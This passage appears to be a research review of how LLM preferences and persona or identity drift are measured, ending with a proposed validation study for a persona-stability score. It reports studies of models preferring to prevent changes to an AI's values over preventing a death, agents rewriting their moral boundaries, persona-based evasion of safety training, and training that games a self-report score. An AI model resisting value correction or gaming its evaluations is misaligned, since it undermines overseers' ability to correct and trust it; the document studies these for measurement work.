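In one control, a plea for effort produced better work on the same tasks, and the judges noticed. This counts against explaining the 51.2% by judges who couldn't tell good work from bad, or by models that had no room to improve. In another control, attaching a harmful outcome to success made the models' work worse, which suggests that they didn't simply ignore the sentence about the sponsor. The interval for the high-ranked side still allows a small effect of up to 3.6 percentage points above chance, compared with 26.8 points for the plea.

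The harmful outcomes are a less exact control than the plea. Zhou and Ackerman chose outcomes that developers had probably trained models to avoid helping with, so the drop in quality may be a mild form of refusal. The drop shows that models respond to some consequences, but not that they would respond differently to two harmless ones.

Zhou and Ackerman also checked whether the outcomes were too similar in value to affect the models' work. Larger gaps in utility didn't produce higher win rates, and even an offer to save 1,000 lives didn't improve the work over no offer at all. Letting the models reason before they wrote essays made no difference either.

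### Whether a real preference has to motivate

Zhou and Ackerman infer that standard methods of eliciting utilities don't find desires that motivate models the way similar preferences might motivate an animal. Even if they're right, the preferences could still be real. A conscientious translator might prefer one charity to another, but wouldn't translate worse because the fee was going to the less favoured one. People also have many preferences they would never work to satisfy, such as for one colour of mug.

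The translator comparison is limited because a translator who already does their best can't try harder. The plea for effort shows that the models could have worked harder, but they didn't do so for 1,000 lives. They may not have believed in the sponsor, although that explanation would have to account for why harmful promises still affected them.

Whether a preference has to act as an incentive depends on the conclusion being drawn from it. If a preference is only a disposition to choose one thing over another, forced choices measure it directly, at least for that kind of prompt. Mazeika and colleagues' safety argument needs more, because they treat utilities as something like goals that guide what a model does. Effort is only one sign of a goal. Zhou and Ackerman cite a 2026 study in which models' preferences predicted which charities they recommended and what they refused to do, while the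 effects on task performance were mixed or absent.

### Values that shift with the task

Even a model's dispositions to choose may differ from one use to another. Mazeika and colleagues found that putting long software logs in the prompt had little effect on GPT-4o's choices, but those logs were unrelated to the choices. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) made the choice part of the task. Five models compared 50 outcomes, either with no stated purpose or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script.

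The overall rankings hardly changed, with an average correlation of .96 between tasks. But 60.8% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two tasks. Both can be true because the 50 outcomes include a nuclear war and small sums of money, which almost any task will leave far apart. The changes happened mostly among outcomes that are harder to compare. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing a death in six of seven world regions, but with no stated purpose it did so in none of them.

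Exchange rates varied more. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five tasks was 2.47 times the lowest. This figure needs some caution because Trhlik and colleagues calculated each rate by dividing one utility by another, and such ratios are unstable when the divisor is close to zero. For example, if one outcome's utility rises by only 0.15, from 0.10 to 0.25, while another's stays at 1.0, the rate falls from 10 to 4, a factor of 2.5. The figure also compares the two most extreme of the five tasks, whereas the typical factor between two tasks was 1.55.

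A separate experiment on the same question, which used rankings of countries, controlled better for noise. In Llama 3.3 70B, changing the task significantly altered the choices in 37% of tests, compared with 10% for paraphrasing and 5% for changing the temperature.

A model might choose differently when writing a Reddit post because its values have shifted, or because it is predicting what a Reddit user would argue. Trhlik and colleagues don't try to separate the two. The distinction matters a lot for the claim that the values belong to the model, but little to a company that wants to know which choices its news-writing tool will make, since it can test the tool on news articles. Trhlik and colleagues also point out that a prompt with no stated purpose is just another context, and its results were often unusual compared with the others, so they can't be treated as the model's "true" preferences.

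### Which claims about coherent values survive

The claim that a model's choices follow a predictable ranking has held up well. Zhou and Ackerman reproduced this result in all 28 combinations of model and domain, and Trhlik and colleagues found that the broad order stays the same when the task changes. However, the ladder results show that a ranking that predicts most choices can still break down when an outcome becomes slightly better.

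The claim that coherence rises with capability has mixed support. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models pairs of tasks and made them carry out the one they chose. When the tasks were questions to answer, more capable models had fewer preference cycles. The correlation between capability and the probability of a cycle was −.67, or −.60 without the six models that most strongly favoured the first or second position. For professional tasks, the correlation shrank to −.25 after a similar exclusion and was no longer significant. In the ladder study, GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the larger GPT-5.4, both with and without reasoning.

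Wang and colleagues argue that models with strong position biases belong in the analysis, because choices that depend on position are incoherent whatever the reason. But if the order of the options was random, a model that always picked the first one would produce cycles in a quarter of triples, even if it had no preference among the tasks. Some of the trend may therefore reflect more definite preferences in capable models rather than contradictory preferences in weaker ones.

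Precise exchange rates depend on the task, on how the model responds to numbers and perhaps on whether it can decline to choose, so they can't be treated as properties of the model. A rate is still worth reporting for the prompt that produced it, particularly if a company plans to use that prompt to make decisions.

The claim that fitted utilities act as goals has the least support. Wang and colleagues come closest to supporting it, because their models had to do the tasks they chose. The models preferred shorter versions of tedious tasks more often than shorter versions of creative ones. This is evidence that models have preferences about their own work, and it could help predict which jobs an agent will pick. It doesn't show that a model would act to bring about the distant outcomes in Mazeika and colleagues' list. To test that, researchers could give an agent a budget and several ways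 to spend it, then check whether its spending follows the ranking from its forced choices.

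## What identity drift scores detect

An agent's choices can be coherent today and quite different next month. Developers use drift scores to measure how much an agent's persona-relevant behaviour has changed from a baseline. Different scores use different baselines, so a high value can mean different things.

| Kind of score | Baseline | Later measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding distance | A persona's answers before a conversation | Its answers to the same questions during the conversation |
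| Judged probes | A model's answers after meaningless filler | Its answers after a real working session |
| Rewritten self-description | An agent's original list of moral boundaries | The list after the agent has edited it |
| Change of model | Repeated runs of one model | Runs of a replacement with the same persona |

### Distance from the first answers

Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, have two language models talk to each other, one of them as a client with an assigned persona. Before the conversation, the client answers three questions about the values that guide it, how it copes with stress and what motivates it. The software repeats the questions during the conversation, but in a separate call, so that they don't affect what the client says next. An embedding model turns each answer into a vector, a list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point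 in similar directions. If u is the vector of the first answer and v that of a later one, then

drift = 1 − (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The score is 0 when the vectors point the same way and 2 when they point in opposite directions. For example, the score for the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) is 1 − 24/25, or .04.

Luo and Laban used the score to test the effect of replacing the client's standard transcript with one that marked every message as either its own or its partner's. In a comparison using 50 personas, this lowered drift on the question about coping by .042 for GPT-4o-mini, .031 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and .032 for Qwen-Plus.

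Luo and Laban read this as a gain in persona consistency, assuming that the questions don't depend on the topic and that rephrasing an answer hardly changes its embedding. The first assumption is doubtful, because one question asks what guides the persona "in this situation". A client who has just received good advice about losing a job should also describe coping differently, and that change would raise the drift score. Longer answers or words picked up from the partner could raise it too.

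Brennan and Cheong (2026), in *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents*, recommend scoring style and stance separately. They asked a sceptical character and an earnest one, both built on the same model, how to give feedback on a friend's weak novel. The two sounded very different but gave five of the same recommendations. An embedding of the whole answer mixes style and stance. It may also miss a reversal of stance, since "I always tell my patients the truth" and "I never tell my patients the truth" are about the same subject in nearly the same words.

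Luo and Laban also had people look for echoing, a much clearer identity failure in which one speaker takes over the other's role, for example when a client starts giving advice. When the same model played both parts using the standard transcript, people found echoing in 82% of GPT-4o-mini's conversations, 41% of DeepSeek's and 19% of Qwen's. With the new transcript, they found none. Drift, averaged over the three questions, fell by .032, .024 and .024 respectively. Qwen's drift fell about three quarters as much as GPT-4o-mini's, although its echoing rate had been less than a quarter as high. Three models are too few to establish a relationship, but the drift score seems to respond largely to something other than echoing.

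### Judged answers after a long session

Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CONTEXTECHO*, study agents that work on software for hours. They copy the conversation at some point, ask the copy a question such as "What's your favorite programming language and why?" and then discard it. A judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, rates the answer from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully assistant-like). An answer that disclaims having preferences gets a 3, and one that simply commits to Python gets a 0. The same model also answers after filler text with the same length and turn structure as the session. The score is

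drift gap = average rating after filler − average rating after the session

Ding and colleagues tested 23 models on a 9,643-step session, mainly using five questions about coding. The gap was at least .30 for 17 of the models. The table shows four of the 23.

| Model | After filler | After the session | Drift gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.95 | 2.57 | .38 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.23 | 1.40 | .83 |
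| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.47 | .83 | .63 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | .88 | .93 | −.05 |

Opus 4.1 looks the most stable, but its ratings after filler were already low, so they couldn't fall much further. GPT-4o drifted by .38 and still ended up closer to the judge's ideal than the other three models had been after filler. That ideal also may not match every model's default persona. Ding and colleagues reversed the drift with a short exchange that included the reminder "You don't have aesthetic preferences". The exchange raised Opus 4.1's rating to 2.77, about three times its rating after filler, so it can't have returned the model to its baseline. The reminder reveals which answers the judge rates highly.

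The study has unusually good controls, and they rule out several explanations:

- Length can't account for the gap between the session and the filler, because the two have the same length.
- A severe decline in ability is unlikely. On simple questions such as 7 times 8, the gap was zero for 21 of the 22 models tested, though a subtler decline might not show on questions this easy.
- The sentence that introduced each question didn't create the effect. Without it, Sonnet 4.5 still had a gap of 1.18 at the position tested.

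Other controls make it harder to attribute the gap to a change in a particular agent. Shuffled sessions and sessions from unrelated projects lowered the ratings about as much as the real one. In Sonnet 4.5, the gap was .68 after a single step, so it didn't build up over hours of work. Questions such as "Who are you?" produced an average gap of only .09 in six models that drifted on other questions. Ding and colleagues accordingly define persona drift as a change in the way a model answers, without assuming that the model has a lasting identity. Claude also wrote the agent's side of the main session, so models from other companies may simply have continued in Claude's style.

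As a check on the judge, Ding and colleagues calculated six features directly from the text: hedging phrases, expressive phrases, commitment to a named favourite, dashes, paragraph breaks and length. Answers that the judge labelled as drifted also tended to differ on these features. This is good evidence that the text of the answers did differ, but weaker evidence about identity, because the judge's labels and the first three features depend on much the same phrases, such as "I don't have" or "my favorite", in the same answers.

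The size of the gap depends on the judge. Across 57 sessions with Claude Sonnet 5, the average gap was +.17 with the main judge, −.12 with a GPT judge, and +.04 by the consensus of five judges. But all the judges rated drift higher in Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 than in Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, so large differences between models are more trustworthy than a small gap in any one model.

The drift gap also doesn't predict every effect of a long session. Ding and colleagues told models to output a single command and nothing else. In the main session, the typical reply from Opus 4.1 was 7.9 times as long as after filler, although its drift gap was about zero. Haiku 4.5 had the largest gap of the four Claude models tested, but its replies grew the least, to 2.3 times the length after filler. Format failures matched the drift gap better, rising by 53 percentage points in Haiku and by 18 in Opus.

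### Drift that came from the padding

An identity drift score can depend as much on the baseline text as on the session. Ding and colleagues found an average gap of .68 when they compared the sessions with an empty conversation, and .20 when they compared them with meaningless filler text. Most of the change from an empty conversation therefore appeared with filler alone.

In *Measuring What Persists*, the padding turned out to explain all of the measured drift in the shape of Ada's responses. The study put three questions to Ada, the agent with stored memory and an identity document, and recorded the first ten tokens of 50 answers to each. If p and q are the shares of each opening for two questions, and m is their average, the distance between the questions is

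distance = √(½ Σ p ln(p/m) + ½ Σ q ln(q/m))

This is 0 if the answers to both questions open in the same ways equally often, and √(ln 2), or .833, if they have no openings in common. The study combined the three distances into a "magnitude", roughly an effective number of distinct response patterns. When all three distances equal d,

magnitude = 3 / (1 + 2e^(−d))

At the maximum distance, the magnitude is 1.604. Ada's magnitude fell to 1.588 after about 143,000 tokens of padding that repeated a single passage of bureaucratic prose. This looked like an early sign of drift towards generic answers, but with varied padding, none of the distances changed up to 150,000 tokens.

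In a second control, the underlying model without Ada's identity document also had a magnitude of exactly 1.604, because almost any model opens its answers to three very different questions differently. Ada could therefore lose all eleven of its values without changing this score.

Comparing answers with and without the identity document works better. The distance between the two answers was .28 for a challenge to Ada's identity and .83 for a request for a status update, so this version of the score is at least sensitive to the document.

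### Edits to a self-description

*MICROVERSE* (Ng, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) simulates 25 Claude Haiku 4.5 agents in a desert where they need water to survive. Each agent has a fixed original persona and a copy that it can rewrite once it has collected enough important memories. The drift score compares the moral boundaries in the two versions.

The software has to decide whether a new line is a revision of an old one. One condition is a word overlap of at least .8, where

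overlap = words in both lines / distinct words in either line

The other is a similarity of at least .85 in the sequence of the text. Lines that don't match count as additions or removals.

If an agent changes "I will not steal water from the weak" to "I will never steal water from the weak", the lines share seven of nine distinct words. That overlap of .78 is too low for a match, so the software counts one boundary as removed and another as added. If an agent changes "I will not lie to my friends about the water" to "I will lie to my friends about the water", the overlap is .90 and the software treats the lines as versions of one boundary. The number of boundaries therefore stays the same even though the agent has given up a principle.

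Ng and colleagues also sort changes using keywords and manual corrections, which can change the results considerably. In one run, the ruthless characters gained a net nine boundaries, but only one after the researchers merged close paraphrases and counted only boundaries that protect others.

The score also depends on how often agents get a chance to edit. Ng and colleagues kept the model and personas the same but raised the amount of memory needed for a revision from 40 to 80 and then 150. The number of agents that changed their profiles within 40 steps fell from five to two to one. Dead agents can't edit their profiles either, so a deadlier desert could also make identities look more stable.

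When agents did make changes in a longer experiment, 27 of the 111 boundaries they added were about self-deception, such as "I will not rationalize inaction as strategy". They may have added these because of what happened to them, or because the prompt showed them both profiles and asked whether they had changed. Running the simulation without personas would help to separate these explanations, but Ng and colleagues haven't yet done so.

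The desert simulation paper states that its drift score records edits to a text, not changes in conduct. An agent that leaves the line "I will not steal" unedited would have a drift of zero even if it stole every day. *Stable Personas* found a milder version of this problem, in which self-reports stayed stable while observers saw the persona fade. The desert simulation records every action, so researchers could check whether agents that drop a boundary from the text then start to cross it.

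### The same persona on a new model

Companies regularly replace the model behind an agent and keep its persona and memories. Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, describe an agent as

A = (M, Σ, P)

where M is the model, Σ the persona and memories, and P the task and prompt format. They change M and keep the rest. The change counts as identity drift if the 95% interval for the difference in behaviour excludes zero and the difference is larger than the one between two sets of runs with the same model.

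Their agent is an office assistant for whom rules are "non-negotiable". It faced 96 workplace situations that each had a rule to follow, most with some pressure to break it. Each model went through every situation five times per condition. In each run, the model first said how it would handle such conflicts, then made a choice, then had to defend it against a challenge. An LLM judge recorded whether the final choice complied with the rule. Compliance rates were 93.8% for GLM-5.3-Flash, 94.5% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and 97.1% for Gemma4-31B.

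| Models exchanged | Difference in compliance | 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM and Gemma | 3.3 points | 0.7 to 6.2 | Drift |
| Gemma and DeepSeek | 2.5 points | 0.1 to 5.3 | Drift |
| GLM and DeepSeek | 0.7 points | −1.8 to 3.5 | No drift |

Repeating the runs with the same model changed the rate by at most 0.8 points. Every model expressed a strong commitment to the rules in every run, so a developer who only asked the agents about their principles would have found no drift.

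Using repeated runs as a baseline clearly improves on a single before-and-after comparison, but the verdicts are less secure. An interval that reaches 3.5 points can't rule out a difference as large as the 3.3 points that counted as drift elsewhere. The intervals are also about as narrow as they would be if the 480 runs per model were independent, but the runs repeat 96 situations built from 12 basic scenarios. Accounting for this could easily widen the intervals enough to push the lower limit of 0.1 below zero.

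Kang and colleagues conclude that identity can survive some changes of model, such as the one between GLM and DeepSeek, but another of their results undermines this. Removing the persona and memories lowered Gemma's compliance by 5.8 points but hardly changed that of GLM or DeepSeek. If the persona had no detectable effect on compliance in either model, their similar compliance can't show that it survived the change. The two models could even break different rules, and so behave differently in up to 11.7% of cases (6.2% plus 5.5%) despite their similar averages.

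The score also counts change in either direction as identity drift, so an agent that moves from GLM to Gemma registers drift because it follows its own stated principles more closely. A better grasp of the rules could produce the same change without any difference in character. The agent could also lose its tone, its memories of colleagues and every value unrelated to compliance without changing the score.

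### Agents that no longer speak as their persona

An agent can also lose a persona while the information about it stays in the conversation, as the assistant Paul did. Fraile Navarro calls this latent identity reversion. In one follow-up, Fraile Navarro greeted ten such agents without using the name Paul. They seemed fine because none visibly treated Paul as someone else, but when asked directly, all ten identified themselves as Claude.

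Most of the drift scores would probably miss this. Paul's written profile hadn't changed, so comparing self-descriptions would show no change. The judge in the study by Ding and colleagues would probably give "I'm Claude, an AI assistant" the top score, because it rates how assistant-like an answer is.

Luo and Laban's procedure could hide the fault, because it supplies the persona prompt along with the test questions. When Fraile Navarro restored Paul's prompt for the test message, all ten agents responded as Paul again. A drift test therefore has to give the agent the same input it receives when it is working.

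Asking agents directly who they are isn't enough either, because the result depends on how coders classify the answers. Agents that still had the prompt typically said they were Paul and also mentioned the model they ran on. Three LLM coders applied Fraile Navarro's original scheme to 17 such agents, and the number they counted as Paul ranged from 6 to all 17, depending on the coder. Under a second scheme, which accepted only answers that didn't mention the model, the count fell to zero. The coders agreed completely when they were asked instead which identity the agent referred to as "I".

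### Measurements inside the network

All these scores rely on what agents write. Researchers can also look at activations, the numbers a network computes while it processes text. The activations at one layer form a vector h. If some direction v in that space corresponds to a trait, the projection

s = (h · v) / |v|

measures how far the activations lie in that direction.

Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Vectors*, find such directions by comparing answers that show a trait with answers that don't. A language model uses a description of the trait to write a set of questions and pairs of system prompts, one encouraging the trait and one discouraging it. The model under study answers the questions with both kinds of prompt. An LLM judge rates the answers, and the researchers discard any answer that doesn't fit its prompt. The persona vector is the average activation for answers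 with the trait minus the average for answers without it.

They did this for evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up, in two small open models. Adding a multiple of the vector to the activations made the models express the trait more. The projection just before an answer also correlated at .75 to .83 with the judge's rating of that answer. Most of this correlation came from differences between prompts that encouraged the trait and prompts that discouraged it. The correlation was weaker among similar prompts, and gradual drift would involve similarly small differences.

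Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned the models in ways that changed their traits. Shifts along a persona vector correlated at .76 to .97 with changes in the matching trait, and at .34 to .86 with changes in other traits. The vectors are therefore partly specific to their traits, but the overlap is large enough that a shift along one vector doesn't identify with certainty which trait changed.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) look for one direction in a model's activations that represents its default persona. They had three open models enact 275 roles and subtracted the average activation across roles from the average for the ordinary assistant. Pushing activations away from the assistant end made the models more likely to adopt other identities. When prompts used a persona to get around safety training, keeping activations within their normal range cut harmful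 answers by more than half. Departures along this direction also predicted persona drift, as Brennan and Cheong note.

In conversations of up to 15 turns, coding kept the models in their normal assistant range. Ding and colleagues note that their long coding sessions had the opposite result. Session length might explain the difference, but the two methods may also measure different things.

#### How independent the internal measures are

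Reading activations is a different method from rating text, so a judge's bias towards long answers can't directly affect a projection. But the trait vector still depends on an LLM judge, which helps select the prompted examples used to build it. If the judge rates flattery as warmth, the "warmth" vector will point partly towards flattery, and its projections will agree with the same judge's ratings because both share this error. The vector may also represent acting out a character described in the prompt, which may differ from any disposition the model has without the prompt.

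Activations also depend on the text, so topic and style can shift a projection. Researchers could reduce this problem by having the model process the same passage in a fresh conversation and after a long session, though the earlier conversation would still affect the result. They could also derive the direction from models trained to have the trait and compare projections onto it with people's ratings of behaviour. Agreement would be much harder to attribute to a shared prompt or judge.

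The causal account of validity requires that variation in an attribute cause variation in the score. Steering experiments test the opposite direction, because the researcher sets the activations and watches the behaviour. If the behaviour changes, the activations evidently influence it, but this doesn't show that the projection responds correctly to changes in character. To test that, researchers have to change the character by some other means and see whether the projection changes too. The training experiments by Chen and colleagues come closer to this, although an LLM judge again rated how much the character had changed.

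After a long session with Qwen3-32B, Ding and colleagues steered its activations back along the Assistant Axis in increasing doses. The projection recovered, but the judge's rating of the answers fell by .24 points. They tested one layer and did not check whether steering made the text less fluent. They also used only four doses, including zero, so the reported rank correlation of −.80 between projection and rating could easily have arisen by chance. Still, the rating did not recover with the projection, which is a reason not to treat the two scores as interchangeable. The axis may track whether a model is acting as an assistant at all, while the judge's rating tracks whether its answers express specific preferences, such as liking Python.

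## A validation study for a persona-stability score

After one long session, an internal measure of persona and a judge's rating moved in opposite directions, and nobody could tell which had tracked the persona. A study can settle such questions only if its designers decide before collecting data which claim to test, which comparisons to make and which results would count as failure.

Suppose the score under test works like Luo and Laban's drift score. An assistant answers ten questions about its role and values before a 40-turn session and three times during it, each time in a copy of the conversation. The score is the average similarity of the later answers to the first ones.

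### The claim

The claim might be: "Among English-language customer service assistants built on different models, those with higher scores lose fewer of their stated commitments over a separate 200-turn session." The persona prompt contains 12 commitments that a program can check, such as asking for an order number before discussing an order. The claim covers only assistants that keep at least 80% of them at the start, because an assistant that keeps few commitments at the start can lose only a few.

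The claim leaves out tone of voice and memory between sessions. *PICon* (2026), a framework for cross-examining persona agents about facts, similarly suggests that style and personality stability may need their own criteria. The claim also covers only change, so an assistant that breaks the same two commitments all day counts as stable. A buyer would also need to know how well the assistant keeps its commitments at the start.

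Published guidance supports this first step but covers little of the rest. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tells evaluators to define precisely and in advance what they measure, list what they exclude, and check automated scoring against human judgements. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. But it deals mainly with capabilities and excludes propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. NIST, the US standards agency, announced draft guidance in January 2026 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. That guidance also concentrates on capabilities, and a comment from Princeton, *NIST benchmark reliability*, urges the agency to widen it.

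### Nine measures

The study measures three traits by three methods.

| | Self-report | Behaviour, scored by a program | Blind human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity stability | The score under test | Share of commitments kept in the last 40 turns minus the share kept in the first 40 ("retention") | How likely it is that one character wrote both an early and a late excerpt |
| Coherence | Agreement with statements such as "My recommendations never conflict" | Share of sets of three linked choices without a cycle | Number of contradictions in one excerpt, reversed |
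| Caution | Agreement with statements about checking before acting, half of them reversed | Share of risky requests where the log shows a check before the action | How carefully the assistant acts in one excerpt |

The coherence and caution measures use only the first 40 turns of a session, so that drift can't affect them. Raters don't know the model, its score or which excerpt came first. Each trait has its own raters, so that one person's overall impression can't influence all three ratings.

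Retention is hard to measure reliably because it is the difference between two correlated shares. If the early and late shares each have a reliability of .90 and correlate at .80, the reliability of their difference is (.90 − .80)/(1 − .80) = .50. If that figure came from five sessions per model, 20 sessions would raise it to about .80.

The nine measures give 36 correlations across models. The table shows what a valid score should do.

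| Correlation of the score with | Prediction | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Retention | About .50, and at least .30 | This is the claim |
| Rated sameness of character | About .50, and at least .30 | Another method should find the same trait |
| Coherence in behaviour or ratings | Positive, but clearly lower | A confused assistant may drop commitments, but it can also stay equally confused |
| Caution in behaviour or ratings | Near zero | A reckless assistant can stay equally reckless |
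| Self-reported coherence | Below the first two | A higher value would suggest a habit of presenting a consistent self |
| Self-reported caution | Near zero | A higher value would suggest flattering self-description |

The other 28 correlations test the comparison measures. Retention should correlate with rated sameness at .30 or more, since otherwise it's unclear what the score ought to predict. The coherence measures should correlate with one another across methods, and so should the caution measures. Otherwise, the score's low correlations with them would mean little. Correlations between different traits should be about as low within a method as across methods. If they are much higher within the human ratings, for example, the raters are probably responding to something general, such as fluency.

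Past results suggest that .50 is optimistic. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, self-reports correlated only .09 on average with people's ratings of behaviour.

Xiong's *Psychometrically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Personas* recommends combining questionnaires and behavioural tasks with measurements of activations. The activation measurements could form a fourth column for open models, but using them would exclude most commercial assistants.

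### Rival measures

The researchers also record each model's score on a standard capability test, its average response length, and how well it follows unrelated instructions, such as keeping every reply under 60 words. Bean and colleagues recommend testing such side skills separately, so that researchers don't mistake them for the property they want to measure.

A valid score should correlate less with each rival than with retention, and it should predict retention beyond what the rivals predict. Suppose the score correlates .50 with retention, instruction-following correlates .60 with retention, and the two predictors correlate .50 with each other. The partial correlation between the score and retention is then

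(.50 − .60 × .50) / √((1 − .60²) × (1 − .50²)) = .29

The score still adds some predictive power, but the instruction-following test costs less to run and predicts better by itself. The overlap between the two isn't all error, because following instructions is part of keeping commitments. Still, a company shouldn't present the whole .50 as evidence about identity.

General knowledge of how AI assistants behave is a less obvious rival. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, had 12 models predict their own behaviour under different conditions in nine evaluations. Even when the models saw the exact test questions, their predictions correlated only .24 with what they did. The same models' predictions about "capable AI agents in general" did as well (.28), and the average of other models' predictions about themselves did better (.35).

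The persona study can use this control by having every model enact the same ten personas. If one model's scores predict another model's retention as well as they predict its own, the scores reflect which personas are easy to maintain. The score might then help someone write a persona, but not choose a model.

### Known groups and interventions

Correlations can't show what makes the score change. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (2026) borrows a method from economists who ask people what they would pay for things that have no market price. The economists can't check the answers against a true value, so they test whether the answers change when theory predicts they should. Such tests can expose faults that checks of internal consistency miss. In *Construct Validity of AI-Administered Cognitive Assessment* (2026), one scale had a respectable Cronbach's alpha of .758, but its scores were clearly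 wrong for the conditions being compared.

The first comparison uses groups that should differ. In Fraile Navarro's experiments, most sessions failed when the software supplied the persona only at the start, and none did when it supplied the persona on every turn. A score that can't separate groups like these isn't worth testing further. Comparing topics would be less decisive. *The Assistant Axis* detected drift most often in conversations about therapy and philosophy, but findings about coding conversations are inconsistent.

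The researchers then make three changes, assigning sessions or copies of a model to them at random.

| Change | What a valid score must do |
|---|---|
| The software removes the persona prompt halfway | Fall where the assistant drops its commitments, and hold where it keeps them |
| The assistant switches to a different style halfway, with the same commitments | Hardly move |
| Training makes the assistant's self-descriptions consistent without changing its behaviour | Not rise |

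In the control sessions for the first change, the software removes an irrelevant passage of the same length, such as the shop's opening hours. The questions about role and values must also be asked without the persona prompt, which would restore what the software had removed. Some assistants will keep their commitments anyway, as Paul sometimes did. Passing this test is only modest evidence, since even a crude score should detect when an assistant forgets its role.

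The change of style is more demanding because embeddings mix style with content, so the program that checks commitments has to confirm that behaviour stayed the same. The researchers should also keep answer length constant. *Back in Style* (2026), a pilot study that measured personas by style alone, found that how well it could tell them apart depended heavily on the length of the conversation.

The third change is difficult to make without also changing retention. When Blandfort and Pawar trained four models to predict their own tendency to agree with statements, the training also shifted that tendency, by .269 in Llama 3.3 70B and .042 in DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Researchers running the validation study therefore have to measure retention again after the training and use only models whose retention changed by less than a preset amount, such as three percentage points.

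A score based on self-descriptions will probably fail this test, because the training targets the answers the score compares. The score could still predict retention among models whose developers do not know about it. But once buyers rely on the score, developers have a reason to train for it, and it would stop being informative.

### How many models

A correlation's confidence interval is easiest to calculate after a transformation:

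z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), with standard error 1/√(n − 3)

For r = .50, z is .549. With 25 independent models, the standard error is .213, so the 95% interval for z runs from .131 to .967, which converts to .13 to .75 for r. With 100 models, the interval for r is .34 to .63.

The interval is so wide that a study of 25 models couldn't distinguish a nearly useless score from a good one, even though the two would support different decisions. If both measures are normally distributed, the chance that the higher-scoring of two random models also has the better retention is ½ + arcsin(r)/π, which is 54% for a correlation of .13, 67% for .50 and 77% for .75.

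Testing discriminant validity also requires a large sample. Suppose the score correlates .50 with retention and .20 with coherent choices, and those two behaviours correlate .30 with each other. A study would need about 100 independent models to have an 80% chance of finding the first correlation significantly higher than the second.

Independent models are scarce. If 100 models came from 20 developers, five from each, and models from the same developer correlated at .7 on both measures, they would provide about as much information as 34 independent models. The interval around a correlation of .50 would then be .19 to .72. Researchers should therefore prefer models from new developers to more models from developers already in the sample. Even the 49 families in the largest Big Five study would still give an interval of .25 to .68.

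Adding personas doesn't add models, but ten personas with two long sessions each would give every model the 20 sessions it needs for a reliable retention score. A hierarchical analysis keeps the two kinds of subject apart. If S(m) is a model's average score and S(m,p) its score with persona p, then

retention = constant + B × S(m) + W × (S(m,p) − S(m)) + developer + model + persona + error

B shows whether models with higher average scores have better retention, which a buyer needs to know. W shows whether a given model has better retention with the personas for which it scores higher, which helps someone writing a persona. Pooling all the sessions would mix the two.

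The developer, model and persona terms represent differences shared by all sessions from the same source. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* recommends stating such a statistical model and its assumptions openly. It also separates performance on a fixed set of questions from performance on the wider population of questions. Estimates of the latter are less certain. Similarly, a result for ten particular personas is more precise than one for customer service personas in general.

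### Results that would count against the score

The researchers publish their rules before the main study, together with the analysis code. The exact limits are partly a matter of judgement, but these would be reasonable:

- The main claim fails if the whole interval for the correlation with retention lies below .30, and passes if the whole interval lies above it. Anything else is undecided.
- The score fails as a measure of stability if it correlates at least as highly with coherence or caution, measured by another method, as with retention.
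- It adds nothing useful if the partial correlation, after accounting for all three rivals, is below .10 with an interval that excludes .20.
- It fails the style test if a change of style moves it more than a quarter as far as removing the persona prompt does in sessions where the assistant drops its commitments.
- If it rises after the self-description training while retention stays the same, nobody should use it to compare models whose developers know about it.
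- The study gives no verdict if retention and rated sameness correlate below .30, or if the reliability of either is below .70.

An observed correlation of .50 passes the first rule with 100 independent models. With 49, the result is undecided, and the correlation would have to reach about .54 to pass. Even if the true correlation is .50, a study needs about 140 independent models for an 80% chance of passing.

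For the interventions, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a threshold of p < .005 for new causal claims about AI, instead of the usual .05. A strong result on one test shouldn't make up for a failure on another. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) similarly classes a claim as speculative if the evidence is insufficient on any one kind of validity.

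Blandfort and Pawar show why fixed rules are useful. After exploring part of their data, they wrote down 13 expected outcomes and tested them on the rest. Nine held, one held partly and three failed. One of the failures concerned a small area of self-knowledge that the first part of the data had suggested.

### Whether the instrument outlasts the models

One objection is that developers will replace many of the models before the results appear. The study would need 2,000 long sessions and 2,000 short ones, about 480,000 replies in total. Zhang and colleagues made 1.24 million model calls for their persona study and used about 907 hours of GPU time for the answers, but later turns in a 200-turn session take more compute because the model has to process a long history.

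Human ratings would add a smaller cost. Raters in the 25-model study earned $2.50 a session, and a median of 37 ratings per model gave reliabilities from .31 to .62. Reaching a reliability of .80 would take roughly 90 to 330 ratings per model. At the same rate of pay, with one session per rater, rating 100 models would cost between $4,000 and $14,000. Comparing long excerpts would cost more.

However, the study validates the score, which can remain in use after the tested models are replaced. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems from 2021, remained in use through many generations of models. Its history also shows how a test can become less valid over time. Bean and colleagues note that models did significantly worse on new questions of the same kind, probably because the original questions had entered their training data. The persona study should therefore keep some commitments and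 questions secret.

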